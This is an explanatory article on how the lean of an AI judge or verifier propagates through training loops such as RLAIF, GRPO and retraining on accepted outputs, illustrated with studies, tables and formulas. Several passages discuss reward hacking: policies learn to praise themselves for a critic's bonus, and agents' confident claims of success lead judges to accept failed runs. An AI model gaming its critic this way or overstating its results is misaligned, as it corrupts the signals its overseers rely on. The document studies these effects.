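# How a harsh or lenient AI critic shapes the model it trains over repeated rounds

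## The training loop and what it means for a critic to lean

Large language models learn much of their behaviour from judgments on their own answers. People used to supply most of those judgments by picking the better of two answers, but developers now give a growing share of this work to language models. In each round of the resulting loop, a model answers a prompt, and a second model, or the same model in another role, scores the answer, accepts or rejects it, or comments on it. The training procedure then changes the first model, or the first model rewrites its answer, and the next round starts from there.

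The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained or revised. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. The *critic* is any model whose scores, verdicts or comments steer the policy. A critic that gives scores or preferences is a judge, and one that only accepts or rejects is a verifier. A critic's mistakes often run in one direction. A harsh critic scores too low and rejects too much, while a lenient one scores too high and accepts too much. This *lean* does limited harm in a single verdict, but in a loop it acts again every round, on answers it has already influenced.

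### Three forms of the loop

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the critic's preferences or scores become the reward that the policy learns to raise. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the name and the method. Its feedback model received a prompt, two candidate answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became labels for training a preference model, which predicts the answer a labeller would favour and whose score served as the reward. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels of harm, although too much training made some of its replies overly harsh.

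Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) then compared AI feedback directly with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. People preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human preferences. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and RLAIF produced a higher share of harmless replies, 88% compared with 76%. A simpler variant had no preference model. The critic rated each answer from 1 to 10 and the rescaled rating was the reward, so any offset in the critic's ratings goes straight into training.

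Self-refinement changes a model's text but not its weights. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, stopping after four rounds or sooner if the criticism gave no reason to continue. In one example, the model adds the numbers from 1 to N with a loop, criticises the loop as slow, suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, and uses it in the rewrite. On mathematics word problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and its solve rate rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points, so lenient criticism had limited the improvement more than any inability to fix errors.

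The remaining form is retraining on accepted outputs. A policy writes eight solutions to a problem, a verifier passes three, and those three are added to the data for the next round of supervised training. If the data train a different model, the procedure is a kind of distillation. *Constitutional AI* uses a similar method in its first stage. Asked for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then criticised its reply as an invasion of privacy, then rewrote it as a warning. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on such rewritten replies. This stage used no reward, but the critic's judgments still affected the weights because they shaped the text the model learned to imitate.

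### Offsets, pass marks and error rates

The simplest lean is a constant offset in a critic's scores. A critic is harsh by one point if it consistently scores essays one point lower than careful readers would, giving a 5 out of 10, for example, where they would give a 6. Researchers in educational measurement call this *severity*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it for twelve language models that graded 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, yet the judges' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores, or subtracting one, doesn't change their correlation with human scores, so two judges can have the same correlation and differ greatly in severity.

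Other measures can improve when a judge loses most of its lean, even if its ratings no longer carry any information. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions of a code-quality judge and kept whichever version came closest to reference ratings on a five-point scale. One rewrite deleted the grading rubric. The judge then returned unusable prose, and the software filled in a default rating of 3 every time. The optimiser kept this version because the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The original judge's 4s and 5s had been further from the human average than a constant 3 was.

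When the critic outputs only pass or fail, an offset in its scores shifts the pass mark. A verifier that scores one point too low and passes answers at 6 behaves like a fair one that passes them at 7. It misjudges only answers whose true quality lies between those two marks, so the damage depends on how many answers are close to the pass mark. Among Sunkavalli's judges, the worst-case share of false fails was 56%, and calibration against a sample of human-scored essays cut it to 10%.

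When answers are simply right or wrong, two rates describe a verifier's errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false-positive or false-acceptance rate as the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false-negative or false-rejection rate as the share of right answers that fail. A lean is an imbalance between the two. Suppose two verifiers each grade the same 100 answers, half of them right. The harsh one fails 15 right answers and passes 2 wrong ones, while the lenient one fails 2 right answers and passes 15 wrong ones. Each makes 17 mistakes, and each has a Youden's J (1 minus the sum of the two rates) of 0.66. But a policy that retrains on whatever passes would get 37 answers from the harsh verifier, about 5% of them wrong, and 63 from the lenient one, about 24% of them wrong.

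### Uniform lean, selective lean and noise

A critic's score splits into three parts:

score = true quality + lean + noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score in this form in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. True quality is something of an idealisation, so experiments instead use a *gold score* from a more trusted measure kept out of training. They compare it with the *proxy score* from the critic that the policy trains on.

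A lean is *uniform* if it has the same size for every response to a prompt. The rating model in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) isolates the uniform part of each judge's lean as a single severity number, which lowers the odds of the next higher rating by the same factor for every text the judge reads. A lean is *selective* if it depends on a feature of the response, such as its length, tone, format or author. Wang and colleagues built selective leans on purpose by adding a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer contained certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout. The labels harsh and lenient are less meaningful for selective leans, because when a critic ranks answers against each other, harshness towards short answers has the same effect as leniency towards long ones.

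Noise pushes scores in no consistent direction. It shows up when a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and then C to A. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such cycles in 5–9% of evaluations by leading models. Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but leaves bias in place. If an answer deserves 6, the critic is harsh by 1, and single scores scatter by about 1 around their average, then the mean of 25 independent scores lands within about 0.2 of 5. That mean is much steadier than a single score but still a full point too low; as Sunkavalli puts it, replication "sharpens a biased number". A training run does this averaging automatically because it draws on thousands of verdicts.

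*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. The preference cycles just mentioned show that this isn't a general law, but it does identify the risk. The optimiser receives only the total score, so a point earned by flattery pushes the policy as hard as a point earned by helpfulness. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the danger of self-reinforcing bias to this.

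### How a score becomes an update

Many of the experiments on leaning critics use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses, 64 of them in the original work, and the critic scores each one. The update depends on the *advantage* of response *i*, which measures how much better it scored than its group:

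$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here *r* is the score, *r* with a bar is the group's mean score and σ is the group's standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from that mean. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The invented scores below for four responses show what a lean does. One critic is fair, another scores every response two points too low, and a third gives response C two extra points because that response praises itself.

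| Response | Fair score | Advantage | Uniformly harsh score | Advantage | Score with self-praise bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.41 | 2 | −1.41 | 4 | −1.51 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −0.30 |
| C (praises itself) | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | +0.90 |
| D | 8 | +1.41 | 6 | +1.41 | 8 | +0.90 |

Subtracting the mean removes the uniform harshness but not the bonus for self-praise, which also lowers the advantages of the other responses. B now has a negative advantage even though it is as good as C, and D has lost part of its lead.

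When scores are coarse, subtracting the group average can remove the training signal. If every response in a group receives the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it. A rollout is one sampled attempt. A verifier with a pass mark set far too high or too low produces many groups in which every response fails or every response passes.

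A second force holds the policy back. Maximising the critic's score alone invites the policy to exploit the critic's errors, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises the score minus β times that distance. The coefficient β, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has it, "prices movement away from the reference distribution". With a fixed reference, the best policy under this trade-off has a simple form:

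$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. A uniform lean multiplies every probability by the same extra factor, which the rescaling cancels.

A selective lean persists through training, and its effect can be large even though the reference policy limits it. Suppose two answers are equally good, one plain and one self-praising, and the reference policy produces them 90% and 10% of the time. The critic adds 0.5 to the self-praising answer's score. With β at 0.5, the odds of self-praise rise by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, and its share settles at 23%. Further training against the same reference leaves it there. With β at 0.1, the share settles at 94%.

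### Amplified, bounded or washed out

The limit in that example holds only if the reference policy stays fixed, and many training recipes update it. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* copies the current policy into the reference at the start of each round. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference periodically because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate and progress stalls. Some other recent work drops the penalty altogether. With a reset after every round, the same critic and β of 0.5 multiply the odds of self-praise by 2.7 each time. The share of self-praise rises from 10% to 23%, then 45%, 69% and 86% after four rounds, even though the critic's lean stays the same.

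In any kind of loop, repetition may amplify the critic's lean, leave it bounded or wash it out. Wahi, writing from months of running prompt-optimisation loops in production, argues firmly that it amplifies the lean: the loop "does not average evaluator error away, it ascends it". Controlled results are less one-sided. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) followed an unwanted bias through five rounds of training in which the reward model also learned from fresh comparisons each time. The share of biased answers climbed quickly towards 100% in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and hardly at all in the fifth. By then both answers in most comparisons had the bias, so few comparisons could teach the reward model to favour it. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly in that last round.

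The critic's lean can also change during training. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied robot and driving policies that improve themselves in rounds, with a judge deciding which new version to keep. The judge was reliable on the data it had learned from but lost that reliability as the loop changed the policy and the data. The driving critic's false-acceptance rate rose from 0.164 to 0.383 on data from Boston, where the manoeuvres it picked were worse than the policy's own choices. Some of the problem was unrelated to the critic, since the loop accepted new versions whose gains did not carry over to unseen driving logs even when it used true scores instead of the judge's.

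## Which way AI critics lean in practice

Language models acting as judges tend to be too lenient. There are many exceptions, and the same judge can be lenient or harsh depending on the task, the threshold, the prompt and the model whose answers it grades. Anyone who uses a critic to train a model therefore needs to measure which way it leans.

### Judges that accept too much

The broadest measurement concerns agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recorded runs of such agents on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators independently marked each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements, resulting in 440 successes and 579 failures. Then 27 vision-language models, which read images as well as text, judged the same runs from the last five screenshots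 and the agent's written record of its reasoning and actions.

Sun and colleagues plotted every judge by the share of successes it accepted and the share of failures it caught. A judge that leans neither way falls on the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. Most judges were on the lenient side, a few of the best were close to the diagonal, and a small strict group included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku. The table below gives the corresponding error rates for six judges. Its last two columns cover a hard subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Of these runs, 70% were failures.

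| Judge | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Successes rejected, hard set | Failures accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9% | 11.1% | 30.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | 13.2% | 12.1% | 57.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1% | 12.8% | 52.3% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.5% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.2% | 53.7% | 1.2% | 98.5% |

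Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and among the strongest judges about two to one. The set has more failures than successes, so even a judge with equal error rates on both would show a ratio of 1.3 to one. The rest of the imbalance reflects the judges' leniency. At the extreme, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted about 311 failed runs and rejected only one successful run.

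Sun and colleagues conclude that every family of judges shares the bias, but some individual judges don't. The strictest of the 27 judges rejected 27.0% of the successes and accepted 7.8% of the failures, or roughly 119 wrong rejections and 45 wrong acceptances. A judge's lean on ordinary cases is also a poor guide to its lean on difficult ones. GPT-5 had almost no lean on the full set but was harsh on the hard set, where it rejected more than half of the successes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more lenient on the same hard runs.

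The leniency probably comes from the agent's own account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the step-by-step text from the judges' input, 22.7% of the verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average. Changes to the screenshots flipped only 5–7% of verdicts. The experiment shows that judges rely more on the text than on the screenshots. A plausible inference is that they can mistake a failed run for a success when the agent ends it by confidently claiming to have succeeded.

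An earlier study of a different task found an even stronger lean toward leniency. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback, an asymmetry that Jain and colleagues call *agreeableness bias*. This bias is hard to see in ordinary accuracy figures because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

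The least lenient judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also recognised the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Adding more judges helped little, because more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 of them. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A veto rule, which rejected an item if any four judges objected, raised that to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The newer judges in *OSReward* caught a much larger share of failures, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

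### What sets the direction

Many critics in training loops are ordinary programs, and these often err in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on what kind of checker it is.

An answer-matching program compares the final answer with a stored reference. Its errors are mostly rejections of right answers, because these arrive in forms that its author did not foresee, such as 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. An answer-matching program rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. The survey also cites Huang and colleagues, who found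 that rule-based checkers recognised 86–93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct.

Programs that check code by running tests tend to accept instead, because a test suite covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and a wrong program can pass it. Adding tests written by a language model can reverse this tendency. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan in which a model wrote extra tests to cover the gaps. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution itself, so they replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

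Language-model judges mostly lean toward accepting answers, including when they grade against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Trained reward models, which output a score without a written verdict, do not always share this lean. The clearest exception in the survey is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, according to figures from El Mansouri and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi report. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, and the natural mistakes of a model in training may be harder to spot, so the 2.0% figure could be too low for real training.

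When a critic outputs a score or a probability, someone also has to choose the pass mark, and that choice alone can make the critic harsh or lenient. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used a Qwen judge to assess a model's answers. At its default threshold, the judge accepted 70–80% of the answers, many of them wrong. When they raised the threshold, it rejected many right answers.

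Training can also shift a critic's lean. Sun and colleagues trained a judge in two stages, the second aimed at failed runs that look successful. The larger version was close to balanced, rejecting 15.0% of the successes in their benchmark and accepting 13.8% of the failures. An older example is JudgeLM-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark quiz answers against reference answers. For eight of these judges, they estimated how often each would answer "correct" when its verdict did not follow the truth. The estimate was 19% for JudgeLM-7B and between 69% and 99% for the other seven.

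Thakur and colleagues also found that the judges closest to human opinion wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. This can be reconciled with those estimates, because the number of each error depends on how many answers are right to begin with. They estimated that GPT-4's verdicts didn't follow the truth in 13% of cases, and that it leaned towards acceptance in those cases, accepting 69% of the answers. If 800 of 1,000 answers were right, such a judge would wrongly accept about 18 of the 200 wrong answers and wrongly reject about 32 of the 800 right ones.

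Even general-purpose models given the same instructions lean in different directions. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify answers that violate human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's ratio was between 14 and 20 to one, but fell to about five to one when the prompt included examples.

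*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent reasoning models as judges of 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. The judges saw the verified answer to each question and averaged 96.5% accuracy. On 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may come partly from favouring output like its own.

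### Telling a judge to be strict

The simplest way to change a lenient judge is to ask it to be harsher. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an undated blog post from the University of Idaho, tried this with gpt-oss 120b as the judge. Four models had classified the sentiment of a sample of 400 texts and explained their classifications, and the judge rated the explanations on nine criteria, each on a five-step scale. The first prompt already told the judge to be "very critical", yet most average ratings were above 4. Overton then added three lines telling it to act as a harsh but fair evaluator.

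Nearly all the average ratings fell, but by very different amounts. Relevance stayed at or next to the maximum of 5 for all four models. Coherence fell by 0.39 to 0.53 points for three of them and by 1.23 points, from 4.86 to 3.63, for the explanations that gpt-oss itself had written. The four coherence averages had been within 0.05 points of each other before the change. An instruction meant to make the judge uniformly harsher had therefore made it especially harsh on the coherence of gpt-oss's explanations. The experiment covered one judge and one task, and it had no human ratings to show whether the harsher ratings were more accurate.

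Longer instructions can make judges stricter as well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with a long one that contained detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of the judges' errors under the minimal prompt and 52.4% under the long one, and the share fell for nine of the ten models. Accuracy barely changed. At the average accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on the 600 answers, so its wrong acceptances would fall from about 17 to 11 and its wrong rejections would rise from about 4 to 10.

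Changing the model shifted the balance by 23 points on average, compared with 18 for changing the prompt. Reducing reasoning effort had almost no effect. These figures could miss some leniency, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed. A wrong answer that nearly every judge accepted would have counted as right.

### The lean moves with the policy

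All the rates so far describe a critic judging a fixed set of answers. In a training loop, the answers change every round, and a critic that catches a weak model's mistakes may miss those of a stronger one.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then check one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly all verifiers caught a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solver was stronger. Verifiers recognized correct solutions at a high rate even when the solver was weak, and that rate rose only slightly with stronger solvers.

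Weak models' mistakes are easier for the verifier to catch because they are often contradictions or visible slips. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but ends in a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those from more capable solvers.

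Harder problems push verifiers the other way, towards rejecting right answers. Verifiers often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are checking, so when theirs is wrong, they reject a right one. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, drawing on the same study, verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A training run that moves on to harder problems as the policy improves could therefore make the same verifier more lenient towards wrong answers and harsher towards right ones.

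Zhou and colleagues compared different models and did not follow one policy through training. Most of the evidence for this drift comes from a verifier without a reference answer and from outside reinforcement learning, so Gupta and Joshi treat the drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have one. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, the driving critic's false-acceptance rate more than doubled on data from a new city, which shows that a shift in the data can have a similar effect inside a loop.

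### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often track a training run by the share of answers that its judge accepts. A leaning judge distorts that number, but if its two error rates are known, simple arithmetic recovers the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. Let θ be the true share of right answers, *a* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it catches. The judge then reports a pass rate of

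$$p = \theta a + (1-\theta)(1-c)$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{a + c - 1}$$

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it passes 47.5 of the 50 right ones and 35 of the 50 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 82.5%. Correcting this for the judge's errors gives (0.825 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.125 / 0.25 = 50%, the true accuracy.

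The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.25. The reported rate changes by only J times the change in the true rate, so if the policy improves from 50% to 60%, the reported rate rises by 2.5 points, to 85%. The correction divides by J, so a 2-point error in the reported rate becomes an 8-point error in the estimate. When J is zero, the judge's verdicts contain no information and the formula can't be used because it divides by zero.

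A judge that is lenient on wrong answers can still understate accuracy when nearly all the answers are right. With the rates in the example, the reported accuracy is too high when the true accuracy is below 93.3% and too low when it is above that. Above 93.3%, the 5% of right answers that the judge rejects outnumber the wrong answers it accepts.

People have to label a sample of answers to estimate the two rates. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the labelled sample. The method brought the bias in six models' win rates close to zero. However, none of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than measuring the win rate directly with the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough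 on an easier benchmark.

Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge each other's feedback, which produced 196 pass rates. From these, they used the same relation to estimate each model's true rate of valid feedback and its two rates as a judge. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points, because the fit reproduced the judges' shared leniency. With labels for five models, the largest error on the remaining one fell to 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote veto.

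Both methods assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges, but Zhou and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and catches 68% of wrong ones when its developers calibrate it. Later in training, the policy is still right only half the time, but its mistakes have become more convincing and the judge catches just 17% of them. The reported pass rate rises from 63.5% to 89%, and the correction, which still uses the old error rates, gives an estimated accuracy of about 90%. To avoid this, the developers would have to re-estimate the judge's error rates on answers from the current policy.

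## When every answer is judged too harshly or too kindly by the same amount

A critic that scores every answer to a prompt 0.15 too low does no harm in several common kinds of training, because they use the differences between scores, which a constant offset doesn't change. The offset matters only when training depends on the absolute score, for example when an answer has to reach a pass mark.

### Where the offset cancels

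When a critic scores every answer too low or too high by the same amount, group-relative training removes the error by subtracting the group's mean score. Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt, with true scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether the critic is fair, harsh by 0.15 or lenient by 0.15.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any positive factor common to the whole group, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Dropout*, so a judge that squeezes its scores into half the range has the same effect as one that uses all of it. The offset cancels even if it varies between prompts. A judge may be harsh on poems and lenient on essays, because group-relative training never compares a poem with an essay.

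It matters that one judge scores the whole group. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models as graders, estimates a constant leniency for each of its five judges. The judges differ by up to 1.10 logits (units of log-odds), about a third of the full range of ability on the benchmark. Scoring a model with a different judge could shift its estimated ability by up to 0.36 logits, but subtracting each judge's constant reduced this shift to 0.06 logits or less. If a developer split one group's answers among such judges without this correction, differences in the judges' leniency would look like differences in the answers' quality.

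Pairwise preferences cancel the offset in a similar way. The usual model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. A judge that scores two answers 0.6 and 0.4 prefers the first 55% of the time, and so does a harsher judge that scores them 0.45 and 0.25. A reward model trained on these preferences can't learn the offset, because the offset doesn't change the preferences.

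The third case is the best policy under a KL penalty, where rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes the offset. If the reference policy produces the four answers equally often and β is 0.2, the best policy produces them 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% of the time, with or without the offset. In this case only an offset cancels, so if the judge halved all its scores, the best answer's share would fall from 64% to 46%, just as if β had doubled.

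A constant offset is also recognisable in the records of a training run, because it moves a judge's whole score curve up or down without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions and regularly scored its answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. A constant offset in either judge could not have made one curve fall while the other rose. A change in the gap between two judges' scores is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

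### Pass marks and the ends of the scale

The offset stops cancelling when the judge converts its scores into pass-or-fail verdicts. The table below uses the same four answers with a pass mark of 0.5 and a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| True score | Advantage from the scores, any constant offset | Advantage from fair verdicts | Advantage from verdicts harsh by 0.15 | Advantage from verdicts lenient by 0.15 |
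|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.58 |

The harsh judge passes only the best answer and discourages the 0.6 answer as strongly as the 0.2 answer. The lenient judge passes three answers and rewards the 0.4 answer as much as the best one. Neither judge ranks a worse answer above a better one, so the offset makes the update coarser but doesn't reverse it.

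In this example, harsh verdicts produce the best policy. With β at 0.2 and the same reference policy, the average true score at the optimum is 0.79 under the harsh verdicts, 0.70 under the fair ones and 0.60 under the lenient ones. A filter that keeps only passing answers as training data gives almost the same averages, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

But a harsh judge has this benefit only if at least one answer passes. With an offset of 0.35, the harsh judge gives the best answer 0.45 and fails all four, while an equally lenient judge gives the worst answer 0.55 and passes all four. In both cases every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Unanimous groups become common well before the pass rate reaches 0% or 100%. With eight independent answers per group, fewer than 1% of groups are unanimous at a 50% pass rate, but about 43% are at 10% or 90%.

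Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this with a lenient pass mark in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and had the verifier accept answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, the models had learned to get close enough that the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so getting closer earned nothing extra, and training stalled at a lower accuracy than with a correct verifier.

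A scale with a maximum can cause the same problem even without a pass mark. If scores can't exceed 1, a judge that is lenient by 0.35 gives the four answers 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00. The best answer's lead over the next one shrinks from 0.89 to 0.28 in units of advantage. With an offset of 0.6, the top three answers all score 1 and get the same advantage. A harsh judge compresses the scores of weak answers in the same way at the bottom of the scale. A lenient judge is therefore likely to cause more trouble late in training, when most answers are good, and a harsh one early on.

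### Training without a baseline

Some training methods use the raw score without subtracting an average. The simplest is REINFORCE, which changes the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its score. A constant offset still drops out on average, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains for any constant that a developer subtracts as a baseline. Its expected contribution to the update is

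$$c \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = c\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Individual updates, however, can become very noisy.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a right answer, worth 1, or a wrong answer, worth 0. Leaving the learning rate aside, each sample raises the log-odds of the right answer by half the score if the answer is right, and lowers them by half the score if it is wrong. The update is then +0.5 or 0, with an average of +0.25. If the judge adds 10 to every score, the update becomes +5.5 or −5. The average is still +0.25, but it would take about 440 samples to reduce the noise to that size. Subtracting the average score removes the noise completely in this example, because both updates become +0.25.

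*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that a constant baseline changes the variance of the updates without adding bias, and that the best constant is essentially the long-run average reward. A critic's constant offset shifts the scores away from this baseline unless the training method tracks the average and subtracts it. Without a baseline, a very lenient critic reinforces whatever answer the policy samples, and a very harsh one discourages it.

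How much a uniform scoring error matters depends on the optimiser. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studied tasks in which the reward drops to zero past a threshold. At a learning rate of 0.00001, policies trained without a baseline repeatedly lost their high rewards, and adding a baseline largely prevented this. At ten times that rate, some runs failed even with a baseline. With an optimiser that adapts its step size, the baseline made much less difference.

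The offset has a systematic effect when the policy learns from answers written by an older version of itself. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that if all scores are positive, the update moves the policy towards the older version's answers, each weighted by its score. If the older version wrote the four answers equally often, fair scores give target shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A judge that is lenient by 0.15 flattens these to 13%, 21%, 29% and 37%, and one that is harsh by 0.15 sharpens them to 4%, 18%, 32% and 46%. Harshness of more than 0.2 would make the lowest score negative, and training on old answers with negative scores can become unstable. Subtracting the group's average removes the offset's effect, but it gives below-average answers negative scores even under a fair judge.

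### Constant error rates and the sign of J

A verifier that only says pass or fail can't be off by 0.15. The closest equivalent of a constant offset is a pair of constant error rates, where the verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability *a* and rejects every right answer with the same probability *b*. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, write the average verdict on an answer as

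$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a + J\,r^{*}, \qquad J = 1 - a - b$$

where *r*\* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The false-acceptance rate enters as an offset, which the group average removes, as Gupta and Joshi point out. What remains is the true difference between right and wrong answers, scaled by Youden's J.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to a policy trained with GRPO. Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. A right answer passes with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one with probability *a*, so the overall pass rate is

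$$q = (1-b)(1-p) + ap = 1 - b - Jp$$

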